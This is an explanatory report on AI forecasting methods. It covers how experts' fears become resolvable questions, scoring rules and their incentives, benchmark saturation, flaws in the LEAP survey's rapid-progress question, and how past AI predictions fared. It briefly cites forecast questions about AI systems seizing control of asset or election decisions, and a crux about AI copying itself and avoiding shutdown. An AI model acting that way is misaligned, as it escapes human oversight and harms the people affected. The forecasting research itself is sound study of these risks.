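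Turning the interviewees' ideas into resolvable questions also changed the ideas. The second question in the table comes from a broad fear that AI systems will take over decisions that determine how people live. It resolves as "yes" if any of several events happens by 2030, such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or preventing at least 5% of adults of voting age from taking part in a national election. Preventing 4% from taking part would not count, although it would presumably alarm the people who raised the concern nearly as much.

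Wording may affect whether an event looks like good or bad news. A reader of the study summary *Conditional Trees* (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if one warning sign appeared, when a scare might push governments to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question. In another of the institute's studies, worried participants thought that a series of warning incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage would make catastrophe less likely, mostly because of the reaction.

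The method is also expensive, and the researchers now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Posting the best questions on a public website is a cheap way to get more answers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites users to forecast extinction, the four most informative indicators, and extinction again depending on how each indicator turns out.

### Questions that locate disagreement

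The institute also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's views on a larger issue. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for short-term cruxes, usually ones that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

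The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of outside events, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

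Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes. The institute's chief executive similarly reports that, in the XPT, progress on benchmarks did not explain people's disagreements about AI's impact. Programmes that ask many questions about benchmarks may therefore fail to resolve disagreements about risk, even if every answer is correct.

The two groups' other forecasts help to explain why. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed more about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond, and high benchmark scores are consistent with both views.

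The participants may still have missed a good short-term crux, and Jhrosenberg and colleagues invited readers to propose better ones. But they think a large disagreement is unlikely to depend on a single near-term question, because people would already disagree less if it did. An organiser who wants to understand such a disagreement should therefore also ask about the later steps in each side's argument, even though some answers will take decades.

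The definition of catastrophe caused another problem. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the report, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and found the emphasis on extinction potentially misleading. The researchers had considered including permanent dystopia but couldn't find satisfactory resolution rules for it, and settled on extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The million-year condition is precise, but nobody will ever be able to confirm it, so even this narrower definition isn't fully resolvable.

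### Benchmarks that don't last

Benchmarks are attractive to people writing forecasting questions because they produce a clear number, often within days of a new model's release. But a question about a benchmark score in 2030 depends on the benchmark still being usable then.

In 2025, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best score an AI would achieve on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score at the time was 19%, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 75%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. LEAP's organisers now have to decide whether to use the revised problems to score forecasts made about the original ones.

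Benchmarks can also become *saturated*, meaning that scores reach the ceiling. FrontierMath's hardest tier, which is separate from the problems behind LEAP's own estimate of saturation, had a best score of about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Later models may be much better at mathematics, but their scores on this tier can hardly rise. Forecasts of those scores would also no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones, because everybody could give nearly the same answer.

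Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make scores saturate below 100%. If the key is wrong for 15 of 100 problems, an AI that solves every problem correctly scores 85%. A forecaster who gave a high probability to a score above 90% would then be scored poorly because of those errors, despite being right about the AI's ability.

Organisers can reduce these problems by naming the benchmark version in the resolution rules and saying what will happen if its owner corrects or withdraws it. They can also add questions about quantities that aren't so close to an upper limit, such as revenue. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one keeps the questions interesting, but it breaks the series of repeated forecasts that LEAP was set up to collect.

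### Precise questions that nobody asked

The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, says that forecasters worry too much about wording, spending weeks on definitions and far less time learning what organisations need to decide. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so they get precise answers to questions they never asked. People who build AI forecasting tools have told him that their users would rather have help finding the right questions than a probability.

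He also thinks that a probability is most useful when it exposes disagreement. Two officials may both call an event "likely", then write down numbers and find they are 40 percentage points apart. Knowing this can improve their discussion immediately, even if nobody ever scores their forecasts.

His experience makes the criticism more credible, although he also runs workshops for officials and has complained that funders prefer platforms and research. LEAP's published procedure partly supports him, because it describes in detail how questions are resolved but doesn't explain how an official's decision leads to a question.

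The usual argument for careful wording is that people can be held to account only for forecasts on questions that somebody can resolve. Murphy and colleagues argue that when a question is ambiguous, people with different views can each claim to have been more accurate. Mayland warns that a hundred people answering a badly defined question may be forecasting a hundred different things. Likewise, if one of the two officials means any system failure and the other means a failure that harms patients, the 40-point gap may come from the wording, and they could spend an hour arguing about a risk on which they agree.

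Careful wording is useful even when nobody plans to score the answers, but it can't make an irrelevant question relevant. Questions about policies are the hardest to make both relevant and scorable. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that conditional forecasts, such as how much different safeguards would reduce the risk of AI cyberattacks, often help decision makers most, but that fitting them to decision makers' needs is still a big challenge. A government that adopts a safeguard can later count the attacks, but it can't observe how many there would have been without it, so it can't check the forecast of the safeguard's effect.

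Organisers can still ask such questions if they say that part of the answer can't be scored. For the part that can be scored, they could speak to the decision maker before they write the resolution rules. The health ministry's organisers might propose asking whether at least three hospitals will lose their scan-reading system for more than a day by the end of next year. They would first ask the minister what she would do if the probability were 5%, 30% or 80%. If she would do the same thing each time, they can drop the question without having to define what counts as losing the system.

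## How forecasts are scored, and who decides what happened

Suppose one health official gives a 30% chance that at least three hospitals will lose their scan-reading system for more than a day by the end of next year, and another official gives 5%. Four hospitals then lose theirs. Neither official was necessarily wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. To compare the two, an evaluator has to score both on many questions, usually far more than an AI forecasting programme includes.

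### Scores that reward honesty

The most common formula is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The official who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the one who said 5% scores about 0.90. If the hospitals had kept their systems running, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.0025.

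The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, then:

Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and (p − q)² is zero only if she states q, so stating q gives her the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference instead of squaring it, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%. Since lower scores are better, she would do better by exaggerating.

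The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who disagree about small chances of disaster. But a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so one careless answer can ruin her record.

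LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, such as the share of work hours that AI assists, it usually asks for three numbers, including a 25th percentile, the value the forecaster thinks has a one-in-four chance of being too high. The scoring rule for that number penalizes an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. A forecaster who says 9% loses 3 points if the true share is 5% and only 1 point if it is 13%. She therefore does best by choosing a number she expects to be too low three times as often as too high.

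Prizes can undo these incentives. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers may encourage people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe. For example, eleven forecasters might all think an event is 60% likely and compete for one prize. If they all say 60%, each can expect an eleventh of it. A forecaster who says 70% instead will win the whole prize if the event happens, which she thinks is 60% likely.

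### Calibration and baselines

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, those she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 10% chance, there is still a 12% chance that none of them will happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 10% for 50 of the events, 5 of which happen, and 50% for the other 50, 25 of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second can tell the more likely events from the less likely ones, so her average Brier score is lower (better), at 0.17 instead of 0.21.

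A panel's combined forecast can be badly calibrated even if its members are well calibrated. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing this for the method they use to pool experts' answers. For example, two forecasters might both start at 50%, and each might then find separate evidence that moves her to 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%.

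A Brier score means little without a *baseline*, the score that a simple rule would get on the same questions. If only 2% of the events happen, someone who says 2% every time scores about 0.02, so even a score of 0.05 is worse than the baseline. Evaluators often report the percentage by which a forecaster beats the baseline. For example, the forecaster who scored 0.17 did 19% better than the one who always said 30%.

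On AI questions, the choice of baseline can determine whether forecasters appear to have done well. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A baseline in which the length doubles every seven months also gives about 3.4 hours, while one in which it doubles every four months gives 6.4. If the answer turns out to be 6 hours, the experts will have done no better than the seven-month baseline and much worse than the four-month one. Evaluators should therefore choose the baseline before the answer is known.

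The baseline should also use the same information the forecasters had. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before that survey closed, so panelists who answered late could have known that AI had already come close to the median forecast. An evaluator who ignored the response dates could mistake knowledge of this result for forecasting skill.

Forecasters who answer different questions are also hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. LEAP's organisers plan to adjust scores for difficulty before they award prizes. Some panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the programme may never score some of its best-informed people on the subjects they know best.

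### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose the true chance of each event is 10%, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 20%. When an event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 10% does better by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. When it does happen, she does worse by 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. Her average lead is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01 per question.

The expected lead of 0.01 is small compared with the luck involved. The lead varies from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The uncertainty in its average, called the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 144 independent questions, the standard error is 0.06/12 = 0.005, so the expected lead is two standard errors, a threshold researchers commonly use to rule out luck.

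Even with 144 questions, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of a clear verdict, because half the time the better forecaster's measured lead will be smaller than expected. The evaluator needs about 290 questions for an 80% chance. With only eleven independent questions, the number in the first annual AI forecasting survey, the forecaster who says 20% has a 30% chance of finishing ahead.

The number needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are and how likely the events are. In each row below, one forecaster states the true chance.

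| True chance | Other forecaster says | Independent questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16 |
| 10% | 20% | 144 |
| 50% | 60% | 400 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,584 |

A few dozen questions can therefore identify a forecaster who is badly wrong, but they can't show which of two good forecasters is better. The last row is the most discouraging for anyone who wants to know whose estimates of rare disasters to trust. The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem, since it would need about 176 questions to distinguish forecasts of 10% and 20%, slightly more than the Brier score needs.

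Adding forecasters doesn't help either. If all 339 experts had answered all 18 questions in LEAP's first three surveys, the organisers would have had 6,102 answers, but one surprising event could make hundreds of them look bad at once. A large panel also makes it more likely that somebody will do very well by luck. The best protection is to test the winners again on new questions. Superforecasters have passed that kind of test, performing well over several years of geopolitical forecasting in a study cited by Murphy and colleagues.

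### Questions that share causes

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions seldom are. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, as in the annual survey, and a much better model may also increase revenue and electricity use.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a set of related questions is worth. Suppose the gap between the two forecasters' scores on one question has a correlation of 0.1 with the gap on any other, where 0 means the gaps are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Then n questions are worth n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. The 144 questions would be worth only about nine, and adding more could never raise that above ten.

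Some of LEAP's questions have parts whose outcomes are much more closely linked. In one, forecasters predict AI's best scores on several benchmarks, and a single model could set all of them. In another, they predict whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. A "yes" for 2027 would also mean a "yes" for the two later dates.

Evaluators can group questions that depend on the same cause and count each group once. If a forecaster beats her rival on 30 of 40 questions, but all 30 depend on whether models improved quickly in 2026, she has been right about one thing. Following forecasters for several years helps more than asking them more questions in the same year, although even a decade of AI progress could depend on one or two developments.

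### When the answer is decades away

Some questions won't have an answer for decades, and others will never have one that everyone accepts. Organisers can instead use a *short-term proxy*, a question that resolves sooner and whose answer should help predict the distant one. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chances that AI progress would speed up rapidly and have large effects on society, given each of several hypothetical results of AI evaluations. Readers can look up the relevant forecast once a real evaluation produces one of those results. But the result won't show whether the forecast was right, and nobody can score the forecasts for results that don't occur.

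Organisers can also give more weight to people who have been accurate on earlier questions. Murphy and colleagues had past accuracy scores for some of LEAP's participants from the general public, and checked whether more accurate people had different expectations about AI. The differences were small, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. Less accurate people tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery, mathematics and self-driving cars, while more accurate people tended to expect more AI investment and more use of AI companions. Giving accurate people more weight would therefore have changed the group's forecasts very little. The comparison can't show whether people who are accurate on short-run questions are also accurate on long-run ones.

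Even questions about observable events may need a judge. If AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, five mathematicians will vote on whether its contribution was original, important, and probably impossible without AI. If the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark change, as they did when Epoch AI revised them in June 2026, the rules require the institute to pay for tests on the original version if it can, and otherwise to consult at least three experts from outside the panel. Testing on the original version keeps the question the same for everyone, but it also keeps any errors in the answer key.

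When no reliable data exist, LEAP's organisers plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. This is a form of *intersubjective resolution*, in which a question is settled by a group's later answers instead of by an external fact.

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait for an outcome by rewarding people for accurately predicting another group's forecast. Suppose two groups estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Each member of one group earns more the closer her estimate is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be well informed and to think carefully, her own honest estimate is a good guide to that median. The organisers can pay her this year instead of in 2100.

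But the method gives people a reason to hide what only they know. If a forecaster has private evidence that the chance is 40% and expects the other group to say 10%, she will score best by saying about 10%. Both groups could also settle on a familiar figure and score perfectly even if it was wrong.

There is some encouraging evidence that these methods work, but not much. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ezra Karger, one of their co-authors, and others, which found that combined expert forecasts of a similar kind proved accurate in hindsight. In November 2025, the institute was still testing which method best encourages accuracy and is easy for forecasters to understand. Researchers can check a method's accuracy only on questions that eventually have an answer. A method that works for forecasting next year's oil price may not work for forecasting human extinction, because neither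 group of forecasters has ever had feedback on such forecasts.

### What LEAP asked about rapid progress

A panel judges the outcome of LEAP's most disputed question. In the first version of the report, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" progress scenario. In this scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, completes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer.

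But LEAP hadn't asked for that probability. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow progress", "moderate progress" or "rapid progress" as the best match at the end of 2030. titotal, a pseudonymous writer, distinguishes three questions in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
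- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress. A footnote described this as the probability that the panel would choose rapid progress, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress itself.

These questions have different answers unless the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right. For example, a panelist might think rapid progress is 23% likely. She might also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slower. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she instead thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her probability is about 28%.

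Readers of the report have to infer what a forecaster believed about AI progress from her forecast of the panel's choice. Suppose she gave the panel a 23% chance of choosing "rapid". If she expected it to choose "rapid" 90% of the time when progress was rapid and 20% of the time when it wasn't, she thought rapid progress was about 4% likely. If she expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either case, she thought it was about 16% likely. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these she believed.

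The question about shares adds another complication, because the best answer depends on the scoring formula. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members. A panelist expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, which she thinks is 23% likely, and 13 to choose it otherwise. If the organisers score her by squared error, her best answer is the mean, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes. If they use the absolute size of the error instead, her best answer is the median, which is 13 because that is the more likely outcome. (The post gives 20 and 11, which don't follow from these numbers, but its argument still holds.)

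| Her answer | Share of the panel | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 votes | 37% | 230 | 12.6 |
| 13 votes | 23% | 298 | 8.3 |

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so she should say 37%, although she doesn't expect 21 votes in either case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and a panelist who gave the result she thought most likely would say 23%.

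Yarrow Bouchard first made the criticism in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), comparing the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%. But under squared error, her best answer is her actual probability, 51%. The institute's method can therefore recover people's beliefs if they understand the scoring and expect the judges to agree. Neither condition is safe to assume for a dispute about how fast AI has progressed.

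At least one forecaster misread the question, which runs to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. David Mathers had told Bouchard to take the results seriously. He later admitted that he had thought the question asked which scenario would get the most votes, and he largely withdrew his advice. One person's mistake doesn't show how common the problem was, but members of the public, who probably had less practice with forecasting, answered the same question.

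Forecasters also had to predict who would vote. The question described a panel in which 40% of the experts were computer scientists and 10% were economists, and the institute promised to recruit a similar one if the membership changed significantly. Elsewhere in their report, Murphy and colleagues say that 22% of the experts who responded were computer scientists and 24% were economists. If 40% of the computer scientists and 20% of everyone else chose "rapid", its share of the vote would be 28% with the first mix of experts and about 24% with the second.

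### The correction and the institute's defence

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This accurately describes what LEAP asked, but it doesn't show how likely experts think rapid progress is, which is what most readers want to know.

The institute defended the question because it wanted answers it could score. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but it will be possible to check how the panel voted. Karger also argued that asking about the panel can separate a person's own opinion from what she expects her peers to say. In his example, a stubborn man called Bob will choose "rapid" whatever happens, but he can still give a useful forecast of how the other experts will vote.

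titotal replies that one number can't separate the two. A panelist who says 50% may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it, or she may think that the panel will choose at random. These are very different beliefs about AI. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that will choose it if it comes true. The direct question would have no score, but it would tell readers what they want to know. The question about the most common choice could be scored by counting votes. The last one is harder to score than titotal suggests, because somebody other than the panel would first have to decide whether the scenario had come true.

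Karger also said the problem did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands. However, only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and readers were especially likely to quote the affected one.

### Whether the slow scenario was slow enough

Bouchard's original objection, which would apply even if LEAP had asked for probabilities, was that the slow scenario describes very fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. As evidence, Bouchard notes that the forecasting website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. People who see this scenario labelled "slow" may treat it as a starting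 point and raise their expectations for everything else, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

One of the report's authors answered that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and might have led to less careful answers. The author also said that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that people read the same description very differently. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

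Benjamin Tereick, a grant-maker who had recommended a large grant to the institute, found the answers reassuring. The average expert gave the slow scenario only a 28% chance, so most experts apparently didn't find it too ambitious as a minimum. Bouchard replied that this can't rule out anchoring, because anchoring might have produced the low figure.

Bouchard is right that a single version of the question can't settle the matter, since wording has greatly changed the answers in earlier surveys. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. In another survey, AI researchers' median date for very powerful AI was 2047 when the question was about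 automating "tasks" and 2116 when it was about automating "occupations".

These examples show that wording can have huge effects, but they don't show that it had one here. The report's author argued that the extinction result mostly reflects how hard it is to collect very small probabilities. LEAP's organisers say they are testing different wordings. For this question, they could randomly give half the panel a version in which the slowest scenario is almost no progress after 2025. If the average answer for "rapid" stayed the same, anchoring would be much less of a concern.

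LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) fixes part of the problem. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a top-10% professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%. Because the question asks about a definite event, nobody has to interpret a predicted share of votes as a probability. But the answer still depends on what experts believe about the panel as well as about AI, and the institute would have to keep a panel running until 2100 to resolve the question.

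## What AI predictions showed when they were graded

Several groups have graded AI predictions after the predicted dates passed. Most concerned benchmark scores, company revenue and other quantities that people could check within about three years. The grades are useful evidence about accuracy over such periods, but weaker evidence about whose views on the distant future to trust, which several of the organisers also wanted to learn.

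### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) analyses the forecasts on those questions, which cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Participants underestimated AI progress, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary of the same results by the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred.

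| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. The product of their probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence of better judgement if the four outcomes were independent, but general progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

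The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and the optimists happened to be more accurate about AI.

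Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

However, individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, which is a poor result by the usual test. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change gets a perfect score on twenty possible disasters if none occurs, but it would have done badly on the questions about AI benchmarks.

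The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat a trend line drawn through past data. An organisation that wants accurate short-run forecasts should therefore use the median of a group, and check whether a trend line would have done just as well.

To find out whose views on existential risk to trust, the XPT's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so considering only the most accurate quarter of participants would leave roughly the same range of opinions about extinction.

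This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because good forecasters may disagree about the long run. Luck also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If differences in skill explained only 40% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.19. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the organisers can check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

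### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The annual AI forecasting survey covers only one year, so its organisers can grade it much sooner. Epoch AI analysed the first edition, which 421 people answered, mostly after seeing it on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They were therefore more worried about AI than most people and expected it to advance faster.

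| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
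| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than an assumption of no further progress, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score most. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because those scores could attract scrutiny.

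The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it mixed two groups that made opposite mistakes. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and those made after it had a median about 10 points too high. The combined median was accurate because of how many people happened to answer in each period.

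Forecasting the effects of AI was harder. Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, and assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

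They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the medians' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. The outcomes also depended on decisions by OpenAI, which removed a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve.

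Some respondents also gave 80% confidence ranges. Across the seven quantities in the table, about 77% of these ranges contained the result, which seems well calibrated. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. Because all the respondents forecast the same seven results, a different result for AI revenue could have noticeably changed the overall figure.

The survey achieved its modest aim of comparing progress with expectations. It did less to identify whose longer-run views to trust, because respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. One reason may be that people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

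### Early results from LEAP

LEAP's panelists seem to have underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports forecasts from late 2025 of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the median forecast for that year is at least 19 percentage points too low. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating the progress of the best AI systems.

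The surprise was probably smaller than these percentages make it look. One reader pointed out that the benchmark's hard section contained only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems.

The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, and the benchmark's owners keep releasing new sets. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15 by luck. Over four sets, its chance of doing so at least once is about 51%. Forecasters should have allowed for this, but an evaluator shouldn't attribute the whole gap to misjudging AI's ability.

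Forecasters seem to have made a similar mistake on LEAP's question about the length of software tasks that AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median forecast was 3 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, close to the experts'. The result METR published in May, more than seven months before the deadline, was already above the public's forecast and nearly as high as the other two.

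These results concern software benchmarks, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that the panel's forecasts are as inaccurate on other subjects. The survey that covered LiveCodeBench Pro also included questions about data centres and the hiring of inexperienced staff, where slow construction or a weak economy could make the forecasts too high. Superforecasters' record in the XPT is also not a safe reason to adjust their AI forecasts upwards. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

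LEAP can achieve its aim of summarising what experts believe even if those experts underestimate progress. The underestimates may even help the institute identify good forecasters, because panelists disagreed so much. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. If those forecasters also do well on unrelated questions, that will be some reason to pay attention to their other forecasts.

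### How the AI 2027 team graded its predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the speed of AI progress with its own *AI 2027* scenario. It gave each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted.

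OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six, which gives a multiplier of 2/6, or 0.33. But these periods are so short that the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.5, depending on the exact days in June and October.

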